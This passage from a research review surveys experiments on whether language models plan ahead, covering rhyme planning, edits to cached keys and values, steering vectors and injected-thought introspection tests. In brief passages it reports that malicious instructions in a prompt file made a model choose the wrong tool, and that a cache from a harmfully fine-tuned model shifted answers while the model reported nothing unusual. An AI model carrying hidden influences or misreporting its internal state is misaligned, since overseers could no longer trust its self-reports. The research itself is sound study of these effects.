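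The second test seems less sensitive because the steering was still on, and a strong push towards the new rhyme could hide a modest benefit from a better-prepared line, whereas Maar and colleagues left the model only the words. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because both found that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. The two heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a difference only near the end of the second. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active when a line of poetry is about to end. Information about the rhyme moves into the second line only after these features make the model attend back to the end of the first.

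The models do sometimes prepare over short stretches. In a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had a feature for a specific word such as "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models in ordinary stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even Qwen-3 14B rarely planned several tokens ahead.

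They suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting easier ways of predicting text. Ordinary training may even discourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, so a model never has to continue from a badly chosen one. Training on a model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, might encourage it. Size alone is evidently not enough, since the line break carries the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

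### Articles and answers

Testing whether a plan shapes earlier words is easier when there is only one such word. In the prompt about someone who handles financial records, the model must choose "an" before writing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested the same models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

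Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models worse at writing "an" but had almost no effect on "a". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the cases in which a model had wrongly written "a", even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The asymmetry makes sense because "a" is much more common, and the model writes it by default. An edit can therefore leave the text unchanged because the text didn't depend on the plan.

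To test whether the feature for "accountant" directly promotes the word "an", Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planned noun's feature while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much smaller, so other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", pass the influence on. The models also had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences about how many animals were left. Smaller models could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog", so they lacked the link from the answer back to the verb.

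Maar and colleagues found the same influence on articles in all 23 of their models by steering at the end of a question. They used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and both the noun and the article before it shifted towards the new answer. Steering changed the answer quite easily when either noun would do, but when the question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other raised it to only part of its normal frequency.

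Maar and colleagues think that planning is more spread out across positions in the suggestive questions. The model could instead be working out the answer again from the question. Several words in such a question point to "eye", the edit changes the vector at only one token, and each new token can still attend to the others. Under both explanations, the edit would have less effect as the text contained more clues to the answer, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

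A small experiment with Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changes the model's plan or only its next word. The prompt asks how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and begins the answer with "Now there". Normally the model continues with "are 3". When Maar and colleagues steered the activations at the question mark towards an answer of one, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore doesn't explain the changed number, and the steering must have altered something the model used to choose both. This was a favourable example, since steering changed the number at most 9% of the time across the test questions.

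### Early commitment in two small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems with only the final word missing. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "out", injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability that the missing word would be "around". The probability stayed near 0.00000005 for injections at nearly every token but rose to 0.457 when the injection was at the last token of the prompt.

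A July 2026 note corrects the paper's original claim that this was the planning site Lindsey and colleagues had found. The effective position is the final token of the prompt, whereas in Claude it was the line break, and further experiments showed that the line break has no effect in these two models. The edit therefore acts on the vector that the model uses to choose the next word, so it doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition that a plan concern a word at least two tokens away. Strong effects were also uncommon, with the injected word reaching a probability of 10% in only nine of the 136 tests in the main set on Gemma.

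Jacopin also tried six other methods, including steering vectors and patching, and never got the target rhyme. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors worked in models just as small. The results most likely differ because Jacopin added the vectors at the end of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues added theirs at the word that sets the rhyme. Jacopin's test was also stricter, because the target had to become the most probable word.

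The paper's main claim is that a transformer's decision forms in the lower layers, attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it. For part of the evidence, Jacopin gave Llama 3.2 1B factual questions and replaced the vectors at the subject of a sentence with those of a different subject, four layers at a time. This changed the answer in 134 of 596 cases in the lowest four layers and in none in the top four.

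Jacopin takes this to mean that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12 of 16. But the handoff in Gemma-3-27B would produce the same pattern at the rhyme word, even though the rhyme is still easy to change by editing another token's activations. Once later positions have received the relevant information from the subject, editing the subject won't matter, but editing those later positions still might. In a more direct test on rhymes in Gemma, Jacopin injected a contradictory feature into layers 23 to 25 at up to twice the original strength, and the output did not change. However, these are the last three of 26 layers, so little computation remained for the feature to influence. Jacopin also concedes that the result could reflect how residual streams behave in general.

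### Which failures suggest re-derivation

Gemma-3-27B is the clearest case of a plan held somewhere other than the edited position. Editing the rhyme word in the upper layers fails because information about the rhyme has already moved to the line break, and editing the line break in the lower layers fails because that information hasn't arrived yet. In both cases, an edit at the right layer and position works. An experimenter who had tried only one layer could easily have concluded that the model works out its rhyme from scratch at each token.

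Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are harder to classify. The relevant information is at "fright", but it may be only the word and its sound, from which the model still has to choose a rhyme. If Qwen3-32B works like its smaller relatives, it looks up the sound when the line is about to end. That is closer to re-derivation than to a stored plan, and during the first half of the line it may be doing neither, since it may not have chosen a rhyme yet. A direct test would be to overwrite the cached entries for "fright" halfway through the second line. If the line then ended in a rhyme for the new word, the model had not stored a finished choice anywhere else. If it still ended in "night", either a copy exists elsewhere or the words already written made "night" the natural ending.

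The suggestive questions may be a better guide than the rhymes to what happens outside poetry, because their answers depend on several words. A rhyme depends on one word at a known place, which a researcher can find and edit. The plan for a computer program or an argument would presumably depend on many more words than the answer to a question does. If models re-derive such plans, editing a single position should affect them even less than it affected the answers "eye" and "heart".

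There is little direct evidence so far on whether the handoff occurs in tasks other than rhyming. The heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan task by task, without one general mechanism. Jacopin searched 2.5 million features of Gemma 2 2B for programming types and cooking terms, hoping to repeat the experiment in those areas, but all the hits were ordinary English words, such as "long" and "short" as adjectives. The model could still plan in those areas in a way that the features don't capture. Ma and Rui list prose, code and multi-step reasoning as things still to test.

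## Experiments that overwrite stored keys and values

Li applied the overwriting test suggested for "fright" to decisions instead of rhymes. When a model had to answer directly, overwriting the cached keys and values for the fact behind a decision usually didn't change the decision, because the model had already stored its conclusion in the entries of later tokens.

### Four states of one cache

In the order example, changing the status field from "pending" to "shipped" changes the correct action from cancelling the order to refusing. Li compares four caches at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its action:

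| Cache | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Decision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | "pending" | computed from "pending" | 0 by definition |
| Field only | "shipped" | computed from "pending" | about 0 |
| Full downstream | "shipped" | recomputed from "shipped" | 1.0 |
| Oracle | "shipped" | from a fresh prefill with "shipped" | 1 by definition |

Decision recovery is the share of the change from stale to oracle that an edited cache reproduces. If $m$ measures how strongly the model favours refusing over cancelling, then

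$$R = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

Refreshing only the field's entries gave a recovery of -0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B. The model went on as if the order were still pending, and the edit moved it very slightly in the wrong direction. The same edit gave a recovery of 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 on Mistral-7B.

The full recovery in the third row is limited evidence about the model, because the entries before the field are identical in both prompts, so recomputing everything after the field produces the same cache as a fresh prefill. The field-only result is more informative because it shows that the model hardly uses the field when it decides.

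One of the prompts Li released helps explain why. It has about 958 tokens, and its two-token field gives the role of the user's account, either verified administrator or suspended user. A later rule forbids refunds for suspended users and tells the assistant to escalate the case. Thirty neutral rules, a list of tools and a customer's refund request follow. Once the model has processed the rule, it has information about both the role and its consequence, hundreds of tokens before it has to act. The later positions with the most influence on the decision were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instruction tokens near the end of the prompt. Like the line break in the couplets, these tokens mean little by themselves, but later tokens attend to them.

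Li summarises the result as the field's own entries driving less than 1% of the decision. That figure covers only the field's direct effect on the decision after prefill. During prefill, the field determines everything that later tokens store about it.

### Conclusions written onto later tokens

To find out which later entries matter, Li copied them from the cache with the other conclusion, one position at a time, and ranked the positions by their effect. Copying the eight most influential positions together recovered between 0.74 and 0.79 of the decision on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random later positions.

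Li tested whether these positions only hold copies of the field, in which case the model would still work out its decision at the end, from a copy that the edit had missed. Li left the field alone and changed one token in the rule, so that the rule applied to verified administrators instead of suspended users and the correct action flipped. Copying the later entries from the flipped prompt carried over the whole change, with recoveries from 0.998 to 1.009, while copying only the changed token's entries carried over nothing.

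This rules out copies of the field, but the later entries could still hold a copy of the changed word in the rule. The best evidence against that comes from an experiment in which Li varied the field and the rule so that neither alone gave the answer. A linear probe could still read the conclusion from the later tokens about a third of the way up the network. The answer at the decision position settled only about three quarters of the way up, so the model seems to have combined the field and the rule well before it needed the result.

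Li also gave models a false conclusion by keeping the cache entries for the field and everything before it, and replacing the later entries with ones from a prompt with the opposite answer. All three models followed the false conclusion rather than the field, with recoveries between 0.98 and 1.02. In most cases, replacing just the eight most influential positions was enough. Editing the cache can therefore change a decision if the edit reaches the entries that hold the conclusion.

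Finding those entries can be hard. On Qwen3-8B, refreshing the field and about four later tokens restored the correct decision, but on the smaller Qwen3-4B it took more than 64. Editing a single direction does little. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li found a direction in the residual stream that carried part of the conclusion, but removing it lowered the decision score by only about 0.17. One feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, yet setting it to its value for the other conclusion had almost no effect. Setting the thirty best features together recovered 0.54. A researcher who ablated only the most accurate feature would wrongly conclude that the decision wasn't there.

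Most of these tests replace one stored conclusion with another, so they show that the model uses a stored conclusion when it has one, but not what it would do without one. If someone replaced the influential entries with neutral ones, the model might go back to the field and derive the answer there, or it might fail.

How long an edit to a stored conclusion lasts depends on what the serving system saves. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) describes a scheme that saves residual vectors instead of keys and values. In such a system, an edit to a key or value would last only until the system next recomputed it from the saved residual vector, while an edit to the residual vector itself would persist.

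### Written reasoning reverses the result

All of these models had to give their decision immediately. When Li let Qwen3-8B write a chain of thought first, refreshing the field alone recovered all of the decision (1.00), compared with none of it (0.00) for the same model and edit without a chain of thought.

The stale cache and the field-only cache differ only in the field's entries. If the model reaches the right decision with one and the wrong decision with the other, the reasoning must have drawn on those entries. A model that reasons in writing typically goes back over the facts of the case. When it attends to the field and writes that the user is suspended, the new value becomes part of the text and is available to every later token. The old conclusion is still in the cache, so both it and the newer one can affect the decision.

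Li gives reasoning lengths for only one example. The model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the field-only edit and 249 after a fresh prefill. With the stale cache, it wrote 269 and then acted as if the user were still an administrator. Li describes the extra reasoning after the field-only edit as computation that has moved from prefill into the chain of thought. It might also come from the conflict between the new field and the old conclusion, and one example isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

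This is a fairly pure case of re-derivation, because the model had a stored answer but produced a different one from the information that answer was meant to be based on. The same process could undo an edit that a researcher wanted to keep. If the researcher overwrites the stored conclusion but leaves the field alone, a model that answers directly would follow the edit, as in the false-conclusion test, but a model that reasons first might read the field and arrive back at the original decision. Running the false-conclusion test with a chain of thought would show whether this happens.

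Not every model reads the field again. On Llama-3.1-8B, even with written reasoning, editing only the field was less reliable than adding a line with the new value to the end of the prompt. The added line worked well across Li's tests, including for direct answers. A plain restatement of the new value gave the safe action a probability of about 1.0. A more forceful version, which told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and evaluate the case again, gave 0.81. This makes sense if direct answers depend on what is easiest to read from nearby tokens, because an instruction to reconsider adds no information about what the answer should be.

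### How far the result extends

Li's paper is a preprint by one author at the company Pine AI, and most of its prompts are synthetic. The samples are also small, with eight tasks in the comparison of editing methods on Qwen3-8B and 18 prompts each in the tests on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The field-only result is so close to zero in so many models that a small sample is unlikely to explain it, but the more detailed claims about where the models store their conclusions are less certain.

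The claim that a few specific tokens hold the conclusion is the weakest of these. On Gemma-2-9B, the eight most influential positions recovered 0.96 of the decision, but eight random ones recovered 0.48. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.53. Li used a different task for these two models, which may account for some of the difference. In both models the conclusion was spread over many tokens, so an edit that removed it from the eight most influential positions could leave much of it elsewhere.

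The result also depends on the type of question. When the answer required two steps, or when Li phrased the prompt as an ordinary conversation, refreshing the field alone still recovered almost nothing. But when the model only had to repeat a value nearly verbatim, the field's entries accounted for between 0.25 and 0.63 of the answer. A model apparently reads a fact from the field when it can copy it, but relies on stored results for something it had to work out. If plans are also stored results, editing the facts behind a plan after prefill would do little to change it.

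Li's tests on user memory fit the earlier mechanism less well. The tests change one fact in a long user profile included in the prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B answered directly, refreshing that fact's cached entries recovered 0.55 of the changed decision. Recomputing 16 later tokens as well raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all later tokens raised it to 0.94. Li says these results reproduce that mechanism, and the rise does suggest that later tokens hold conclusions drawn from the fact. But the order example would predict almost no recovery from refreshing the fact's entries alone.

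The layout of the prompt probably explains part of the gap. Li had computed the profile's entries separately, without the conversation, and put the profile just before the question. The model processed the profile before the question, so it was probably less likely to draw the relevant conclusion at that point. The question's tokens could then attend to the fact directly. Llama-3.1-70B was the only model in these tests whose direct answers were clearly better than chance, so there is no second model for comparison. With written reasoning, recovery was about 0.98 no matter how many later tokens Li recomputed.

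Two other memory tests indicate roughly how much a model loses when it can't draw conclusions during prefill. Li compared profiles placed early in the prompt, where later tokens can build on them, with profiles placed at the end. For Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, early placement made no difference at 2,000 tokens but raised accuracy by 0.09 at 16,000 tokens and by 0.16 at 32,000. Written reasoning evidently made up for only some of the missing preparation.

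In the other test, one line of the profile specified which setting governed a request and another gave that setting's value. Li computed the two lines either in the same block or in separate blocks that couldn't attend to each other. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decision agreed with that of a full recomputation in 76% of 80 cases when the lines shared a block, and in 46% when they didn't. Both lines were in the cache either way, so the model had the information it needed to connect them at the end, but it often failed to. For two unrelated facts, the drop from using separate blocks was only four percentage points. A model therefore can't always rely on re-derivation, at least when it has to answer at once and the answer takes two steps.

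### Evidence from methods for updating long prompts

Engineers meet the same problem when an agent changes a passage in the middle of a long prompt, for example to replace an outdated search result. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) processed the old and new prompts in full and compared the value vectors of the tokens that followed the change. The similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was between 0.68 and 0.75 right after the changed passage and between 0.97 and 0.99 at the far end of the text.

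Going by these figures, one would repair the entries close to the change and leave the rest. Yang and colleagues found that this left errors. With only the nearby entries recomputed, the models continued the text exactly as they would have after a full recomputation in 81% to 87% of cases. They then recomputed a few more blocks of entries, chosen in different ways:

| Model | Nearby entries only | Plus random blocks | Plus blocks with the most attention |
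|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 81% | 95% |
| GLM-4-9B | 86% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 89% | 97% |

The blocks that received the most attention lay far from the change, on average about three quarters of the way through the remaining text or further. Their entries had hardly changed by the similarity measure, but the small change mattered because later tokens relied on them. Li found the same effect on a smaller scale. Recomputing the roughly 15% of tokens whose entries had changed most gave the correct decision with a probability of only 0.13, compared with 1.00 for a full recomputation. The size of a change in the cache is a poor guide to its importance, so a researcher looking for a stored plan can't just check the entries that differ most between two prompts.

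*KVEraser* supports Li's main result but also complicates it. In one of its tests, a long text gives two different "magic numbers" for the same key, and Qwen3-8B has to forget the first one after prefill. Deleting the cache entries for the passage with the first number didn't work reliably, because later entries already contained information from it. Telling the model to ignore the passage didn't work reliably either, nor did recomputing 15% of the later entries. Each of these methods either did badly on the shortest texts or got worse as the text grew longer. Recomputing every entry after the passage worked almost perfectly.

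But editing only the passage's entries, and leaving the later ones unchanged, also worked. The researchers trained a small add-on to the model to produce replacement keys and values for the passage, so that the model's answers would match those for a text without the passage. In texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the model then gave the right number almost every time.

Li's field-only edit inserted the entries that the new value would normally have, which contained nothing to counteract the stored conclusion. The trained entries do counteract it, because a later token that attends to both them and the stale entries gets a mixture in which the two partly cancel. An edit at the source can therefore work even after the conclusion has spread, as long as the edit is trained to compensate.

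However, the later entries still contain the information, and the compensation was less complete on harder tasks. In one of these tasks, malicious instructions in a file in the prompt made the model choose the wrong tool. The trained edit restored the right choice more often than any other shortcut, but less often than full recomputation. Hiding a plan's influence on the training questions is weaker than removing the plan, because a different question might still bring it out.

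### Replacing recent text with another topic

These studies change a passage or a fact. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced much larger parts of the cache. They asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for a technical explanation of the variables in espresso extraction and their effects. Partway through the answer, they replaced the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cached positions with entries from a text about the life cycle of a star.

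The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 the replacement covered every layer. Replacing only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The overall rate of about 20% therefore understates the effect of replacing every layer. If the runs were evenly divided among the three settings, 108 covered every layer, and the topic changed in roughly 59% of those.

Replacing the entries in a quarter of the layers unsurprisingly did little, since the entries in the other layers still came from the text about coffee and each new token could attend to them. The partial edits did have smaller effects. In one run, Qwen3-14B had reached item 8 of a numbered list when the entries in the last quarter of the layers were replaced, and it then wrote items 6, 7 and 8 again. When the entries in the first quarter were replaced instead, the list continued normally. Ganesh and colleagues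 take this to mean that the last layers help the model keep its place in a list.

Even with every layer replaced, the outcome was hard to predict. Qwen3-8B wrote answers of up to 2,048 tokens, with the replacement at about token 819. Replacing 25% of the positions had no visible effect for about 800 tokens, and then the model moved on to stars. With 50%, the text broke down into repetition. With 75%, the model switched to stars at once and wrote about nebulae, supernovae and black holes, but near the end it produced a neat table of coffee extraction variables and their effects.

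Ganesh and colleagues interpret the table as a plan that the model made early in its answer and kept in the part of the cache they hadn't replaced. The star text gives no reason to write about coffee, so something in the surviving entries must have led to the table, but it isn't clear whether that was a plan.

The model could probably also still attend to the user's question in every run. Replacing 75% of the positions at token 819 leaves about the first 205, which include the question and the opening of the answer. In the most extreme setting, with a replacement about 205 tokens into a 1,024-token answer, about 50 positions remain, and the question is only a dozen words long. The user asked for variables and their effects, which is close to the headings of a two-column table. A model that had finished with the stars and attended to the question again could easily start a table then, without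 having planned one.

The table also appeared consistently in runs where the topic hadn't changed, so it seems to be how these models normally end an answer to this question. It is therefore a good marker of the question's influence, but the models could return to it without any memory of an earlier decision. When Ganesh and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, the median answer was 2,034 tokens long, whether or not the topic changed. They suggest that the early cache determines the length, though they note that the default settings may contribute.

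The table meets the forward condition for planning only if the information behind it was already about a table. There is little sign that it meets the backward condition, because the several hundred tokens about stars did nothing to lead up to it. A fairer test would replace the cached entries for everything the model had written and keep those for the question. If the table still came back, the opening of the answer wasn't needed. Replacing the question's entries and keeping the opening's would test whether the opening is enough. Li's work suggests a third possibility, that the model decides on a table during prefill and stores that decision on the last tokens of the prompt. Testing this would require replacing the entries for those few tokens separately.

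All runs used the same two topics and the same family of models, with written reasoning switched off. The experiment shows that replacing most of the recent cache can leave part of the original task in place. It doesn't show whether the model used a stored plan or derived the plan again from the question.

### When a model can do without the prompt's entries

How much a model still needs the prompt's cached entries depends on the layer and on how much the model has already written. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, varied both. They replaced the prompt's entries from a chosen layer upwards, either before the model had written anything of substance or after it had written a set number of tokens, and left the entries for the model's own text unchanged. The neutral replacements were either zeros or entries from a prompt with the same length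 and the same user and assistant turn markers, but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's request.

Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, normally solved 90% of a sample of 100 school maths problems. When the top six layers were replaced from the start, it solved 88% with the filler but only 48% with zeros. When the top nine were replaced, it solved 1% with zeros and repeated single words endlessly. It did better with the filler but made mistakes. In a problem about a 30% discount on dog grooming that costs $100, it calculated a 10% discount. In another, it changed the people's names.

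The top layers therefore depend little on the prompt's content, though they do need something prompt-like to attend to. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's form, such as its turn markers and positions. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that zeros are far from anything a model normally encounters. A key of zeros gets the same score from every query, so it disturbs how each head divides its attention. This is a reason to be wary of ablating entries by setting them to zero. If the output collapses, the entries may have held information the model needed, or the zeros may have disrupted the rest of the computation.

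Replacing the entries later did less damage. With the filler in the top nine layers, Qwen3-4B got back to 87% if it had written 25 tokens first. With zeros, it had to write about 170 tokens first. The recovery with zeros is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's normal answers had a median length of 147 tokens, so more than half of them would have been finished before the replacement could affect them. The recovery with the filler is more interesting, because most of the solution was still unwritten after 25 tokens. By that point, the model may have copied what it needs from the prompt into the entries of its own text, or the lower layers may supply it.

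In lower layers, the content of the prompt's cache entries matters a great deal. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues wrote programming tasks that each named an algorithm, then replaced one prompt's entries with those from another task. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked to sort points by their distance from the origin using merge sort. After it had written 15 tokens, the researchers replaced the prompt's entries from layer 12 upwards with those from a task that sorted email addresses using bubble sort. The model kept the function name for sorting points, but the body of the function used bubble sort and split email addresses at the "@" sign.

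This edit clearly changed what the model was going to write. The function name was already in the text, and the entries in the lowest 12 layers still came from the original prompt, but neither was enough to preserve the original approach. If the model had stored a plan to use merge sort in the entries for its first 15 tokens, the new prompt entries overrode it. More likely, the model hadn't stored such a plan yet and was still taking the algorithm from the prompt. When the replacement entries came from an unrelated task about prime numbers, the model wrote a function that had the right name but searched for primes. With the neutral filler, it called Python's built-in sorting function instead of using merge sort, and the code passed all the tests.

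This content matters in the middle layers, which is consistent with where Li found stored conclusions. In Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, the attention head that contributed most to reading the stored conclusion was in layer 26. If Qwen3-4B is similar, it makes little use of entries above that depth, which would explain why the filler is harmless in the top six layers and slightly harmful in the top nine. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only a rough match. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

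Removing the prompt's entries from all layers can do serious harm, even late in a long answer. *Random Attention* (2026) compares ways to shrink the cache while a model reasons at length. Deleting parts of the written reasoning at random did little harm as long as the whole prompt stayed in the cache, but losing the prompt was catastrophic. The established method that had kept the least of the prompt gained up to 22.5 percentage points on a set of hard science questions when the researchers made it keep the whole prompt. The prompt appears only once, but long reasoning tends to repeat itself, so a deleted stretch of it usually has a near copy elsewhere. This makes it more plausible that the coffee table came from the question, because Ganesh and colleagues replaced recent entries, which a model can often do without, and left in place the ones it depends on most.

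## Experiments that edit earlier text and then stop

Although stored conclusions can make an edit fail, as in Li's experiments, the same storage can also preserve an edit's effect. If a researcher steers a model only while it processes the start of a conversation, the keys and values from that part keep the effect of the steering, and later tokens can still attend to them.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming, they computed a steering vector from pairs of prompts like "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything". They added this vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and sent a second message asking the model whether it detected an injected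 thought in its previous message. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

The text was the same with and without steering, and steering was off when the model processed the question. Any difference in the answer therefore came from the first turn's cached entries at layer 21 or above.

When the first message only explained that the experimenter could inject thoughts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the message also explained how the KV cache carries information forward and summarized earlier evidence that Claude models can detect injections, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

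The effect was larger inside the network than in the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the vector at an earlier layer to see which token is most likely at that layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they didn't test this. They note that Macar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Gemma3-27B, where ablating directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

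### What the cache keeps

Any strong disturbance might make a model more likely to answer "yes", so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors.

The experiment also included questions unrelated to injections. The injection barely changed answers to obvious questions, such as whether the Earth is a planet. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than the answer about injected thoughts. Some of the effect may therefore come from the injection changing answers that the model was unsure about, although the 39.1-point rise with the KV cache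 text is larger than any of these shifts.

A better sign that the concept itself persists is that the model's activations reveal which one it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order, again with the steering off, and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice,

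$$I = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{concept})$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. A model that always chose correctly would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66.

That prompt, which differed from the one behind the 39.9%, asked in poetic language whether anything was "echoing" and came with a text on the history of introspection in psychology. The prompt used with the KV cache text gave 1.05 bits with that text and 0.61 without it. All of these figures come from layer 62. The information dropped in the final layers, so the figures measure what a researcher can read from the network rather than what the model would answer. Accuracy also varied widely between concepts. With the best prompt, the layer 62 readout identified an injection of programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread.

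Two larger models gave different results. The table shows accuracy, the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so 50% is chance:

| Model | Without the KV cache text | With the KV cache text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The text made Llama-3.3-70B answer "yes" 97% of the time even without an injection. Such questions are hard to use as a test for edits, because wording that works for one model fails for another. The models also don't seem to identify what was done to them. Telling Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, falsely, that the experimenter had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than either, with accuracies of 68% to 84%. The model could answer that question by using a concept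 still active in the cache, without recognising that anyone had put it there.

In a more exploratory experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues computed the first turn's cache with a version of the model fine-tuned to behave harmfully, then continued with the original model. Answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether social media is bad for mental health, shifted by 11.9 points on average, while the answer to the question about injections shifted by only 0.8. A cache can apparently influence later answers even when the model doesn't report anything unusual, so the model's denial is poor evidence that the cache is unaltered.

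### A word the model didn't choose

Developers can prefill a model's reply, which means writing the start of it and letting the model continue. This is different from the prefill phase that fills the cache. Jack Lindsey, who also led the couplet study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used prefilled replies to test whether a model keeps a record of what it was about to write.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the models typically answered that it was an accident.

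He then injected the vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the forced word. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as its own, and in the published examples it also made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect appeared for injections slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting an unrelated word's vector didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced word, while the model processed the question. So the concept has to be in the activations before the forced word, not just when the model answers the question.

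The model could judge the word by working out again from the sentence what it would have said (re-derivation), or by comparing the word with a prediction it had stored. Lindsey thinks that Opus 4 and 4.1 rely at least partly on stored predictions, and suggests that certain attention heads make this comparison, using a query that represents the word in the reply and a key that represents the word the model intended.

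Such a record would have to be in the KV cache. The text contains only the forced word, and the residual vector from which the model would have chosen its own word doesn't carry over to the next step. Only the keys and values for the tokens before the reply remain, and the injection changed this set.

However, a model that re-derived its prediction would use the same cached entries. If the sentence's entries now suggest bread, "bread" looks like a natural response to the sentence even if the model never stored a prediction. In a related test, Opus 4.1 could still copy a sentence word for word during an injection, but this shows only that information about the words survived. A better experiment would leave the sentence's entries unchanged and replace the entries for the last few tokens before the reply with entries from a run in which the model was about to say "bread". If the model then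 accepted the word, it would be using something stored after the sentence.

Even then, the record would concern only the next word, so it wouldn't count as planning state. It would show that a model can go back to an earlier prediction, which is a step towards storing a longer plan. Lindsey also used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment, and the concept vectors may carry unintended meanings. Most other Claude models showed weaker effects.

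### Replications on open models

In the main experiment, Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected thought and kept the steering on while they answered. Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, focusing on detection rather than the forced words.

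Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and never reported one when there was none. It named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guesses.

In another test on Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald steered the model through the question and stopped just before the answer, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had stopped before the question. The model still reported injections nearly as often as with continuous steering, so whatever causes the report survives in the cache. However, when the injection was at layer 50 or above, the model mentioned the right concept much less often than with continuous steering. For injections up to layer 40, there was no significant difference.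 Lederman and Mahowald take the drop as evidence that naming the concept depends on continued steering. But an injection at a high layer also changes fewer cached entries, so later tokens can get less information about it from the cache.

The replication also found reasons to doubt that a "yes" means the model has detected an injected thought. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was just as likely to say that the experimenter had injected a thought into a different model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text. If so, a model may process a sentence with "bread" injected much as it processes a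 sentence about bread, which would favour the re-derivation account of the forced words.

These doubts are about introspection. An edit only has to leave something in the cache that affects later tokens for its effect to outlast the steering, and the fixed-text experiment shows this fairly directly. But it measures the effect only over a short distance. The injection covered the whole first turn, and the test came right after one further question, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a long answer.

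### One change to the cache instead of continuous steering

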